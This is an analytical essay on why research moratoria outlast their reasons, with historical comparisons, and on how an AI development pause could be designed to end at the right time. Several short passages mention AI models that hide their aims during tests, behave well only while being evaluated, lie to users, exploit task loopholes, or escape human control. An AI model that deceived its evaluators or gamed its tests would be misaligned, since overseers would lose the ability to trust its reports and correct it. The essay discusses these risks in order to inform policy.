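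The halt on embryo research persisted partly through neglect. In 1974 Congress imposed a four-month moratorium on federally funded research on living fetuses and embryos while a commission studied the ethics. The health department then replaced the moratorium with rules that required an ethics board to review proposals. The board's charter and funding expired in 1980 and nobody renewed them, so researchers needed approval from a board that no longer existed. Congress turned this de facto moratorium into a legal ban in 1985 and lifted it in 1993. Since 1996, a clause in the annual budget has blocked federal money for research that destroys embryos. Congress has to renew the clause each year, and Herzog and Parson found that it had done so every time.

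The halt on commercial whaling also had a review date. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to set all commercial catch limits to zero from 1986 and to reassess the decision using a scientific report due in 1990. The report found that hunters could safely take whales from some populations. Member countries kept the moratorium anyway, saying they first needed a system to enforce catch limits. Negotiations over that system stalled, and the chairman of the scientific committee resigned.

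### Comparing the halts

The table scores ten halts on seven features that might explain their length.

| Halt | Length | End condition | Review date | Reviewing body | Sponsor with money at stake | Research exemption | Work continued elsewhere | Stigma or moral objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US pig tissue, 1997 | 3–5 months | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | A little | Little |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | 7 months | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little | Only two types halted | No | Little |
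| US gain-of-function funding, 2014 | 38 months | Yes | Target, missed | Yes | Little | Yes | Yes | Some |
| Australian animal cells, 2004 | 5 years, longer in practice | Vague | Yes | Yes | Little | No | Yes | Some |
| Canadian xenotransplants, 2001 | At least 14 years | No | No | No | Little | No | Yes | Some |
| German reactors, 2011 | Permanent | Vague | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Strong |
| Human cloning, 1997 | Permanent in many countries | No | Rarely | Rarely | Little | Cells only, in some countries | Little | Strong |
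| Commercial whaling, 1986 | 40 years so far | Vague | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| US money for embryo research, 1980 | 46 years so far, with a gap | No | Yearly since 1996 | Lapsed | Little | Private money allowed | Yes | Strong |
| Psychedelics in Schedule I, 1970 | 56 years so far | Circular | No | Only on request | Not until the 2010s | Yes, but slow | A little | Strong |

Strong stigma or moral objection best distinguishes the long halts from the short ones. None of the five halts that faced it ended within ten years. Of the other five, the three with a specific end condition ended within 38 months, and the two without one lasted at least five years.

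Review dates made less difference than you might expect. Australia kept to its date, but Germany, the whaling commission and the US Congress all continued their halts after reaching theirs. The FDA's hold on pig tissue had no review date and was the shortest of the ten halts.

A sponsor with money at stake helps only if it can do something to end the halt. Diacrin, for example, could develop the tests the FDA wanted. German power companies also had money at stake, but they could not change voters' minds. The lack of a sponsor may matter more. After Sandoz left, LSD had no manufacturer to lead a revival.

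Research in other countries put surprisingly little pressure on governments. Trials of pig islets abroad, for example, did not lead Canada to make a decision. Exemptions may even help a halt last by giving its most determined opponents a way around it. Japan hunted thousands of whales under the research exemption to the whaling moratorium, and left the International Whaling Commission only in 2019.

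The comparison is rough. Seven yes-or-no features can combine in 128 ways, so ten hand-picked halts can't show which feature made some of them last. Anyone scoring the halts also knows how each one turned out, and may see strong stigma wherever a halt lasted. A long halt can also create stigma, since people tend to assume an activity is illegal for a good reason.

Still, the pattern has a plausible explanation. Herzog and Parson sort moratoria into three kinds: those that manage a risk, those that mark a conflict of principle, and those that help negotiators reach a deal. Evidence can settle a dispute about risk, such as whether a virus infects patients, but not a dispute about principle, such as whether people may destroy embryos.

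### The burden of proof

Once a halt is in force, the job of persuading the government shifts from its supporters to the people who want to resume. The vote for the whaling moratorium was 25 to 7, just over the three-quarters majority that the commission requires. Lifting the moratorium also requires three-quarters, so a little over a quarter of the votes can now preserve it.

People also tend to favour whatever is already in place. In experiments published in 1988, the economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser gave people hypothetical choices, such as how to invest an inheritance. Participants chose an option more often when it was described as the existing arrangement.

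The burden on researchers depends on how the rules are worded. Under the 2017 framework, scientists had to show that no safer method could answer their question equally well. Lipsitch pointed out that they could always pass by asking a narrow enough question, such as whether one strain could evolve to spread between ferrets. The 2026 policy puts much more of the burden on researchers. They must declare in writing whether their work might fall under the ban, and those who fail to recognise and report banned work can lose federal funding for up to five years. A careful scientist might well avoid a harmless experiment because it resembles banned work.

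### Who gets the blame

Officials are more likely to get into trouble for harm they allowed than for benefits they prevented. In 1974 the FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, complained that he could find no case of a congressional committee investigating the agency's failure to approve a drug, while the hearings held to criticise its approvals were too numerous to count. Senator Kennedy's 1966 hearing on the lost LSD research was a partial exception.

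Ordinary people judge risks in a similar way. In 1990 the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people whether they would vaccinate a child if the vaccine could kill. Many refused even when the vaccine was less likely to kill the child than the disease was. Stopping a trial likewise feels like the safe choice, because any deaths that follow come from the disease.

Germany's closure of nuclear reactors shows how much hidden harm a halt can do. In 2019 a team of economists estimated that air pollution from the fossil fuel plants that replaced them caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year. Nobody can identify which people died because of the closures, so ministers don't have to answer to their families.

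The bias weakens when the people losing out can organise. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter found in 2002 that the FDA approved drugs faster for diseases with wealthier patient groups and more press coverage. People with alcoholism in the 1970s had no comparable lobby for LSD, and few patients knew enough about the treatment to miss it.

### Lost researchers and new reasons

Short halts leave a field's researchers in place. When the gain-of-function pause ended in 2017, Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had led one of the two bird flu studies, still had his group in Wisconsin and was ready to propose the experiments he had put off. After a halt of ten or twenty years, the experienced people have retired or moved to other subjects and students have had no reason to replace them, so the field has lost the people best able to produce the evidence that would end the halt.

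How quickly this happens depends on whether researchers can find money or partners elsewhere. In 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for embryonic stem cell research to existing cell lines. The economists Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern estimated that American output in the field fell 35 to 40% below what it would otherwise have been. The shortfall was mostly in the first few years, after which leading universities and scientists with foreign collaborators closed much of the gap. Psychedelic researchers had fewer alternatives because most rich countries tightly controlled the drugs.

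Equipment and supply chains disappear too. During the gas shortage of 2022, Germany wanted more electricity but kept its last three reactors open for only three and a half extra months. The operators had planned for closure, and running the plants much longer would have required new fuel.

The reasons for a halt can change. Countries voted for the whaling moratorium partly because they feared extinction and distrusted the population figures. They also objected to the cruelty of the hunt, and that objection remained after scientists had judged some populations safe. Supporters of a halt rarely all have the same reason, so answering one concern may persuade only some of them. The US government halted gain-of-function research in 2014 after accidents in its own laboratories, but when it acted again in 2025, it cited COVID-19 and research in China.

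A new reason for keeping a halt can still be a good one. A pandemic that killed millions is relevant to the regulation of dangerous viruses, whatever its origin. But officials should have to defend the new reason openly, as if they were proposing the halt for the first time. The whaling commission's members avoided doing so by asking for one more safeguard.

### When a long halt is right

Some halts persist because the reasons for them still hold. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 cloning attempts, and in 2018 Chinese scientists implanted 79 cloned embryos in monkeys to get two healthy babies. No responsible doctor would offer a woman those odds, so the safety case against human cloning remains strong after almost thirty years. The case for the FDA's restriction on primate organs also remains strong.

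The benefits of a halt are also hard to see. Suppose a type of experiment has a one in a thousand chance each year of causing a pandemic that kills ten million people. Stopping it would save 10,000 lives a year on average, but in 999 years out of 1,000 the only noticeable difference would be the missing research. The 2014 pause may have prevented a disaster or nothing, and we can't tell which from three years without one.

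The FDA's delay in approving thalidomide is a rare case in which the avoided harm is visible, because other countries sold the drug. Around 10,000 children worldwide were born with severe deformities, very few of them in the United States. The FDA's caution would have looked like pointless obstruction if every country had waited. Countries can be compared this way when a drug harms only the families who use it, but not when the danger is a contagious virus. Americans could catch a virus that escaped from a foreign laboratory even if their own government had stopped the research.

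## Could a pause on AI outlast its reason?

No government has yet paused developing advanced AI, so nobody knows from experience how long a pause would last. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who later co-founded a company that aims to automate jobs, argued in 2023 that a pause could easily last too long. In 2026, Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his early warnings about AI, described a different way this could happen.

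### Barnett's forecast

Barnett put the chance of a long legal restriction on advanced AI at between 10% and 50%. He counted only restrictions with no fixed, predictable end that would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years, compared with leaving developers alone. He defined advanced AI as systems that could do nearly all human intellectual work for less than $25 an hour.

Governments could bring about a lasting halt by banning advanced AI outright, as many have banned human cloning. They could also announce a temporary pause and then extend it. Barnett's example was Germany's 2011 nuclear moratorium, though that is a weak precedent. Or governments could keep AI legal but regulate it so strictly that nobody could build it. He compared this to nuclear power in the United States, where capacity has barely grown since 1990.

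Barnett expected governments to extend a temporary pause by default, partly because nobody knows how to prove an AI system safe. Many researchers worry that a capable system might hide its real aims during testing, so passing the tests would not prove it safe. Barnett doubted that developers could supply proof within decades if the law demanded it.

His other reason was compute overhang, the computing power that builds up while a pause stops anyone from using it. Chip makers would keep improving their products, and companies might keep buying them. When the pause ended, developers could use all of this computing power at once, and AI might improve suddenly instead of gradually. Officials who expected this would hesitate to lift the pause, and the longer they waited, the bigger the jump would be.

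The overhang would make an AI pause more dangerous to end with each year it lasted, a trap like the loop in Schedule I. But officials could lift the limits in small steps, as *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) envisages.

Barnett's range combines the chance that governments impose a ban with the chance that the ban lasts ten years or more. Such a ban could be justified throughout, so the range is not the chance that a pause outlasts its reason. If there is a 50% chance of a serious ban, his lower figure implies that one in five such bans would last that long, and his upper figure implies that all of them would. The upper end is hard to defend unless you think a ban is very likely.

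### What has changed since 2023

Barnett thought the case for an AI catastrophe was too abstract to justify a long pause, since it drew on little evidence about real systems. GPT-4, the leading model at the time, seemed to understand human morality about as well as an ordinary adult. Evidence of misbehaviour has accumulated since then. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites documented cases of newer models lying to users and exploiting loopholes in their tasks, despite their developers' efforts to stop them. These cases make the rationale for a pause stronger than it was in 2023, though they do not show that a catastrophe is coming.

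He also thought that opinion was moving towards an indefinite pause, and he was right. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that by September 2026 there were bills to ban it in the United States and Britain. By then several heads of AI companies were also calling for a slowdown, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

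The American bill shows how easily people can confuse a pause with a ban. Senator Bernie Sanders, who introduced it with Representative Greg Casar, described it as an immediate global pause. According to a summary quoted in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), the bill would pause all AI development in the United States and ban systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance. Violators would face 20 years in prison. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, could accept a pause of some years but opposes the bill because he considers it a permanent, unilateral ban.

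Barnett's doubts about proving safety have held up. In an experiment Finke describes, paid testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Finke adds that many developers treat provable safety as unachievable.

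Barnett's point about the falling cost of training AI also matters more now that people have written detailed treaties. Using an estimate of the human brain's computing power, he suggested that developers could eventually train human-level AI with about 10^24 arithmetic operations, which cost roughly $1 million in 2023. Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban any training run above that same number. If Barnett is right about the brain, their limit would one day permit the kind of system they want to prevent. They expect models trained at the limit to improve, so they would let governments change the limit and would restrict research into better algorithms. This supports Barnett's view that a long pause would have to become stricter over time.

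### Bostrom's "permaban"

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. The last is that a brief moratorium "calcifies into a de facto permaban", or that governments keep extending it without making it permanent.

One possible cause is that people care much more about harm or discomfort if they face it now than if they would face it later. Bostrom's example is a swimmer who has decided to go in but balks at the edge of the cold water. A council in charge of an AI pause might sincerely plan to end it in five years. When the day came, the risk of ending it would feel immediate, so the council would set a new date, and the same thing could happen again.

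The delay could also continue without anyone being inconsistent. Suppose the people in charge are always healthy and middle-aged, and are willing to wait 30 years for a safer system because they expect to live that long. Thirty years later, their healthy, middle-aged successors would have the same reason to wait. Old and sick people would prefer an earlier launch but would never be in charge.

Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this kind of procrastination, so the danger depends on who imposes the pause. If a leading company stops to use its lead for safety work, the pause ends when a rival catches up. A government can stop all the companies in its territory, so its moratorium can last longer. He thinks a moratorium is more likely to last longer if it comes from a political movement that stigmatises superintelligence than if officials adopt it for technical reasons. The danger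 is greatest under a tightly enforced global ban, because AI development could not continue anywhere.

The medical cases support only part of this. The FDA's hold on pig tissue was short, even though a government imposed it. When Sandoz decided on its own to withdraw LSD, no rival took its place, so competition limits a company's pause only if someone else wants to sell the product. Canada's long halt on pig cells showed that having rivals abroad doesn't guarantee a quick end either.

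### When would the reason be gone?

Many supporters of a pause would say they want what Barnett and Bostrom describe. Scher and colleagues propose halting progress towards superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which they say could take decades. They consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning. Some of Barnett's critics replied in 2023 that developers could still build anything they had shown to be safe, and that it would be foolish to go without a brake just because we might not need it for long.

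Supporters are right that a long pause isn't necessarily too long. If superintelligence is still likely to kill everyone after 30 years, the reason for the pause remains valid. But they also need to be able to tell when that reason no longer applies. The 2025 statement calls for "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence will be safe and controllable, and for strong public support. It is unclear how many dissenting scientists would prevent a consensus. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised the general problem when he responded to Sanders by asking "Pause to do what?", according to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026). Patel also argued that a pause could make an AI takeover more likely.

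Bostrom would end a pause much sooner. His basic model counts the expected years of life of people who are alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, provided it doesn't kill them. Waiting gives researchers time to reduce the danger, but people die of other causes in the meantime. If the risk that superintelligence kills everyone is p, and research reduces it at a steady rate r, the best time to launch is when

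p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1/40) and m₁ is the rate with it (1/1,400).

Suppose the risk of extinction from AI starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recommends, in its tables, a wait of 9.4 years, by which time the risk would have fallen to about 19%. In this model, a pause that continued any longer would have outlasted its reason, but most supporters of a pause would regard a 19% chance of extinction as a strong reason to continue.

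The result is also sensitive to the death rate. In this model, an average of 40 remaining years implies that 2.5% of people die each year, but the actual figure is about 0.75%. With the lower rate, the formula gives an optimal wait of about 20 years, until the risk has fallen to 6%. The best wait for people now alive is probably somewhere in between, because their death rate will rise as they age.

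The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects to the whole approach because Bostrom counts only people who already exist and gives no weight to the future generations that extinction would prevent. Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence.

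Bostrom has answered similar objections in online discussion. He compares his analysis to advice for a patient considering surgery, which can be useful whoever makes the final decision. He also says that he has covered future generations in earlier papers and that the implications of different moral views are worth working out. This is a fair defence of the model, but it also means that a government can't use the model alone to decide when to end a pause.

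Häggström's criticism does little to weaken the warning about a permanent ban. If future generations count, an extra 20 years of waiting is a small loss compared with extinction. But a permanent ban would deprive all those generations of whatever good superintelligence could do, which makes it a much worse mistake. His demand for consent resembles Fritz Bach's in the debate over pig transplants, and it too could remain unmet long after scientists had settled the technical questions.

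Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, takes a position between these two in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He thinks a well-coordinated world would slow down for at least several years, but he warns against demanding formal proof or near-total consensus before resuming. Instead he asks what another year of delay would achieve, and by his rough figures it is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. The lower figure reflects the yearly chance that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys civilisation, and the higher one reflects the yearly rate of ordinary deaths.

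This is a better test than an absolute standard because it can require officials to resume even if some danger remains. But it can also require them to resume when safety research has stalled, which will seem perverse to anyone who thinks the remaining risk is large. Officials would also have to estimate a change of less than one percentage point in a risk for which experts' estimates differ by tens of points.

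### Would rivals end a pause first?

Other critics instead expect a pause to collapse while there is still a good reason for it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next competitor might need a couple of years to catch up. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks slowing the AI race could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties. China has reportedly called the American proposals for a slowdown a "Cold War tactic".

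Better algorithms would also weaken a pause. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Algorithmic progress would probably slow during a pause, since researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could probably hold a pause for a few years, but that holding one for decades would be very difficult.

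Barnett accepted much of this. He compared AI to tax havens, which survive because any country that refuses to go along with the others can get rich. He thought stopping AI for decades would probably take a world government with intrusive powers, because training would keep getting cheaper. If a ban made chips eleven times more expensive, and the price of computing kept halving every two to three years, computing would return to its original price in seven to ten years. Max Hodak, a brain-implant entrepreneur, made a similar objection in November 2026 after Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause. According to *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026), Hodak said a ban on AI training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state".

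The difficulty of enforcement is a serious objection to a pause, but it also makes a very long pause less likely, because countries that dislike surveillance may well abandon it before they accept a world police force. Barnett can't cite this difficulty as a reason to fear an endless pause while treating it as a minor obstacle to one.

Rivalry might end a pause at about the right time. Carlsmith gives an example with two countries. The chance of extinction is 50% if only your country races, 60% if only the other does, and 10% if both go slowly. If your rival is racing, you have a reason to race too. But if your rival is waiting, racing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, so you may prefer to wait even without a treaty. If safety research then succeeds and racing adds only two points, the temptation to race becomes much stronger, and the pause is likely to break down around the time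 the reason for it fades.

Each country would act on its own estimate of the danger, and the most optimistic one would leave the pause first, so an early end is more likely than a late one. Arms control agreements have often ended this way. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, and the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Finke surveyed these and several other treaties on weapons and the environment, and found that none sets out specific criteria for ending the whole agreement once it has done its job; countries mostly negotiated rules for leaving.

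But rivalry can also keep a pause going after its reason has gone. Suppose an American company develops a safe system, and an international body has to approve it. The company would have to show its methods to inspectors, some of whom might pass them to China. Carlsmith expects governments to resist such disclosure, so the evidence that could end the pause might stay secret. Harold Abramson ran into a similar problem in the 1960s, when Sandoz kept its safety data on LSD confidential.

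### How AI differs from LSD and pig tissue

| | Psychedelics | Pig tissue in 1997 | AI | Effect on the risk that an AI pause outlasts its reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Patent expired and the supplier left | Small companies wanted to resume | Companies earn billions | Lower, unless investors leave |
| Who is at risk | Mainly the patient | Patients, families and the public | Possibly everyone | Higher |
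| Evidence during a halt | Required new trials | Doctors could test past patients | Researchers can study existing models | Lower if the pause allows research |
| Stigma | Strong | Little | Growing | Somewhat higher |
| Rationale | Doubts about benefit, safety and abuse | One virus | Several separate dangers | Higher |

The clearest difference is that no company was willing to pay for large trials of LSD or lobby for its return, whereas AI companies would have strong financial reasons to do both. Diacrin had a similar incentive in 1997, on a much smaller scale, and it quickly met the FDA's conditions. With AI, this incentive makes a pause more likely to end too early, because companies would concentrate on passing whatever test ended the pause, whether or not the test still measured safety.

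That assumes investors keep funding AI during a pause. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on the momentum of investment and that a pause "probably equals an AI winter", meaning a collapse in funding and interest. Investors did abandon pig organs for years after Novartis pulled out. But AI companies could keep earning money from their existing models during many kinds of pause, while neither Sandoz nor Imutran could earn money from a halted product. A short pause is therefore unlikely to drive everyone away, but a long one might.

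An AI winter or a compute overhang could prolong a pause, but the two are unlikely to be severe at the same time. If investors leave, companies will buy fewer chips, and the sudden jump when the pause ends will be smaller. If investors stay, the overhang will grow, but so will the number of rich companies demanding permission to resume.

AI is much more like PERV than like LSD because it puts other people at risk. A patient could accept the danger of an LSD session, but nobody can accept the danger of superintelligence on behalf of the rest of the world, so officials would be more afraid of resuming too soon. With PERV, the FDA could rely on tests to catch an infection early, but Scher and colleagues doubt that humanity could recover from a failure at the most advanced levels of AI. If they are right, monitoring after launch is not enough, and officials would need much stronger evidence beforehand.

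Such evidence would be hard to get. Researchers could look for PERV in 160 people who had already received pig tissue, but they can't launch superintelligence 160 times and count the results. This gives a pause a reason to last longer and makes it harder to tell when that reason has gone. On the other hand, safe superintelligence might help nearly everyone, whereas most people had little to gain from pig kidney transplants. Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day, and some of them would have a strong interest in ending a pause.

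A pause on AI would not have to stop all the relevant research. Researchers could keep testing existing models for deception and other faults, much as doctors tested patients who had already received pig tissue. This is an advantage over LSD, since only new trials could have shown that the drug worked.

Tests of today's models may reveal little about more capable ones, just as clean results from pig cells revealed little about the risk from an engineered pig's heart. Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can work on the actual system, so they may learn slowly during a pause that begins too early. Scher and colleagues would prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer, which some safety work may do unintentionally. If officials interpreted such a rule broadly, the pause could prevent the research needed to end it, as Schedule I did for psychedelics.

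Stigma makes a long pause more likely, though AI would probably attract less of it than LSD did. Sending people to prison for building a certain kind of AI would make the work seem disreputable and could discourage politicians from reopening the question. But AI is already a familiar tool in offices and schools, while few people had used LSD when Congress banned it. Talented young researchers also want to work on AI safety, whereas an earlier generation was told that studying psychedelics would ruin their careers. The stigma may attach mainly to superintelligence, which nobody has used and which companies would find harder to defend than a popular product.

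The strongest reason to expect an AI pause to overrun is that it would have so many purposes. The FDA stopped pig tissue trials because of one virus, and it told companies which tests would satisfy it. People want to pause AI because it might escape human control, help terrorists make biological weapons, destroy jobs, start wars or give a few people too much power. Scher and colleagues see this as an advantage, because people who don't worry about losing control of AI may still support a halt. Having so many purposes would help get a treaty signed but also make it harder to end.

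If researchers proved that they could control superintelligence, workers who feared for their jobs would have no reason to change their minds about a pause, and governments that feared a rival's military power might worry even more, since the rival could now control its system. Finke notes that countries would have to agree on both the reason for a treaty and its goal, and that somebody might spend money to keep the restrictions after safe AI became possible. A pause by one company over one dangerous behaviour in one model would be far easier to end, because everyone would know what the company had to fix.

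## How could a pause be written so that it ends when its reason does?

Whoever drafts an AI pause can give it an end date, a review date, a test for resuming, an exemption for research, a body to review it, and a rule about who has to prove what. Each of these prevents one kind of failure but allows another, so a pause probably needs several.

### End dates and review dates

A fixed end date keeps a pause from continuing through inertia, because somebody has to act to extend it. But the danger may outlast the pause. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. The ban lapsed in 2004 because Congress did not renew it, not because anyone had shown that the weapons had become less dangerous. A company that knows when a pause will end can also wait it out without fixing anything.

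An expiry date doesn't guarantee that a pause will end, because legislators can extend it. In 1998 Congress passed a three-year ban on new state taxes on internet access, partly to protect a young industry. It kept renewing the ban and made it permanent in 2016, though the industry was well established by then.

A review date requires officials to reconsider a pause, as Australia's did in 2009, but the result may depend on what happens if they can't agree. If a council splits evenly on whether to continue the pause, a sunset clause ends it, while an ordinary review date leaves it in force.

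### How renewals add up

Suppose officials impose a six-month pause and renew it at the end of each term with probability r. On average the pause lasts 1/(1 − r) terms, or 0.5/(1 − r) years. The first three rows of the table assume r stays constant. In the last two rows, the chance of ending the pause starts at 10%, then shrinks or grows by a tenth of its value after each renewal.

| Chance of renewal | Average length | Chance of lasting more than ten years |
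|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 year | About one in a million |
| 90% | 5 years | 12% |
| 95% | 10 years | 36% |
| 90% at first, then rising | No finite average | 40% |
| 90% at first, then falling | 3.2 years | Under 0.1% |

A council that renews a pause 95% of the time makes it last twice as long on average as one that renews it 90% of the time, though the two seem almost equally cautious. If the chance of renewal keeps rising, the pause has a 36% chance of never ending, even though nobody ever votes to make it permanent.

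A pause could become more likely to be renewed as researchers leave the field, because fewer people remain to produce the evidence for resuming. Investors may leave too, as wolajacy fears. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk of an extremely long pause, because people are unlikely to forget about a technology that could do so much good. Interest in AI would probably survive, as she says, but it wouldn't be enough to give officials the evidence they need that resuming is safe.

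Drafters could counter a rising r by requiring a larger majority for later renewals, such as two-thirds after the first three years. That would make it harder to extend a pause out of habit, but it would also let a minority end a pause that was still needed.

### A test for resuming

If a pause states the condition for ending it, developers can end it by doing something useful, as they could when the FDA required a PERV test in 1997. Officials also know which evidence matters. But if nobody can meet the condition, the pause becomes permanent. Barnett worried that requiring proof that an AI system is safe would have this effect.

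A test can also be too easy, especially if developers can keep retaking it. If a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing each attempt, and the attempts are independent, a developer that tries ten times has a 65% chance of passing at least once. The rules should therefore count failures as well as passes, or require developers to change the model before trying again.

A date and a test work better together than separately, because the date forces somebody to apply the test, which gives them a reason to decide one way or the other. The drafters still have to say what happens if the result is unclear.

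### Bostrom's testing model

In Bostrom's basic model, the recommended launch date depends on assumptions about the risk and how quickly it falls. A more elaborate version replaces the date with a policy for responding to test results.

The model begins when developers have a system advanced enough to launch but do not know how dangerous it is. The chance that it would cause a catastrophe could be any of seven values between 1% and 99%, all equally likely. Safety work then reduces the risk, quickly at first and more slowly later. Each time the work has reduced the risk by another fifth, researchers run a test. A system with a 30% risk of catastrophe has a 30% chance of failing it. After each result, the people in charge either launch the system or continue the safety work.

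The estimated risk starts at 50%, the average of the seven possible risk levels. If we ignore the safety work between tests, one pass lowers the estimate to about 20%, and a second lowers it to 12%. If the system fails the first test, the estimate rises to 80%. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait longer if it keeps failing, which is impossible with a fixed date. Under this policy, systems that were not very risky to begin with typically launch within a year or two.

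The tests are crude even in the model, where a system with a 20% risk would pass five in a row about a third of the time if its risk stayed the same. Bostrom says such tests are better at separating "clearly terrible" from "not obviously terrible". He also warns that their value depends on decision-makers being willing to act on the results.

The model assumes that a riskier system is more likely to fail a test. That assumption does not hold if a dangerous system can recognise a test and behave well until it is over. A string of passes would then be weak evidence of safety, and a policy based on them could end a pause too soon.

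A government that also gave weight to future generations would probably want more passes before ending the pause, but it could still use the same kind of rule, in which failures extend the pause and passes bring its end closer.

### Are current evaluations good enough?

Evaluations of AI models in 2026 can find many dangerous faults, but they cannot yet show that a highly capable model is safe. That October, the evaluation group METR reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk that its Claude models would cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's wishes. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards. This reasoning would be little help in ending a pause, because a pause is meant to hold back more capable models.

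One popular kind of test would require a company to submit a safety case, an argument that its model will not cause harm or escape human control, and to halt development if outside auditors were not convinced. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, says nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. He expects auditors to approve dangerous models, because they would have to rely on loose judgments while under heavy pressure to let the company continue.

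Barnett started from a similar premise and reached the opposite conclusion, that a demand for proof could stop AI for decades. Either outcome is possible, because a nervous regulator could reject every safety case and one under commercial pressure could accept them all. Either way, the end of the pause would not depend much on whether the model was safe.

Evaluations are more useful for a narrower pause. Testers can measure how often a filter blocks requests for help with a biological weapon, or whether hired hackers can steal a model. These tests can mislead too. In Finke's example, members of the public quickly defeated the protected system after paid testers had failed to. A sensible test would include a period when anyone may attack the system. Passing it would justify lifting a pause imposed over misuse, but not one imposed because an AI system might escape human control.

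### The burden of proof and the reviewing body

When the evidence is unclear, the burden of proof can decide whether a pause ends. Suppose evaluators put the chance of a catastrophe between 1% and 20%, and the law sets the limit at 5%. The pause continues if developers have to show that the risk is below the limit, but ends if the government has to show that it is above.

It makes sense to put the burden of proof on developers at first, because they have the models, the data and the money to study them. But if nobody can meet the standard, the pause becomes permanent. A law could shift the burden to the government after some years, though developers might then wait for the shift instead of improving their evidence.

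Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, proposes principles for an American law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants the government to be able to block the training or release of a model that presents "an unacceptable risk to the public", with a well-defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, supports the power in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). But he thinks disputes over such decisions are unavoidable because the science of judging AI risk is so immature.

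Naming a reviewing body makes someone responsible for applying the rule. But the body can stop working, as the American ethics board for embryo research did when its charter expired in 1980. A pause that depends on a body's approval should therefore specify who takes over if that body loses its funding or fails to meet. The body also needs technical staff who don't depend on the companies for their next job. Publishing its reasons would make it harder to renew a pause without saying what still had to change.

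### Room for research

An exemption for safety research lets scientists keep producing the evidence that could end a pause. It could also keep r from rising, since researchers would have less reason to leave the field.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of computing power that AI companies use to make their models more capable. Companies would use the rest for work such as safety research and serving customers, and independent auditors would check the figures. In one example, the share for capabilities research falls from 64% to 19%, while the share for other research rises from 4% to 11%. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which progress speeds up rapidly as AI takes over AI research, by about a year. They think a year is probably not enough and want governments to use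 the time to agree on more durable rules.

Safety research is hard to define. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, can make it both safer and more useful to customers. Companies would have an incentive to call as much of their research as possible safety work. But if auditors accepted only research with no commercial use, they might exclude the most important safety work.

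Bostrom warns that an exemption for national security could move AI development from civilian companies to the armed forces, where there would be less public oversight and more interest in destructive uses.

### Anthropic's pauses

Amodei rejects a full pause on AI as "infeasible and undesirable", but he announced several smaller restraints at Anthropic on 30 November 2026. These and other restraints from 2026 end in different ways.

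| Pause or proposal | Condition for ending | Date | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training delay | Better security and alignment | January 2027, extendable | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's release pause | Better misuse filters | None | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's wait before using a new model for capabilities research | None | 14 days after training | Nobody needs to |
| OpenAI's September training pause | Confidence in additional safeguards | None | OpenAI |
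| OpenAI's proposed capability limits | Adequate safeguards at each threshold | None | – |

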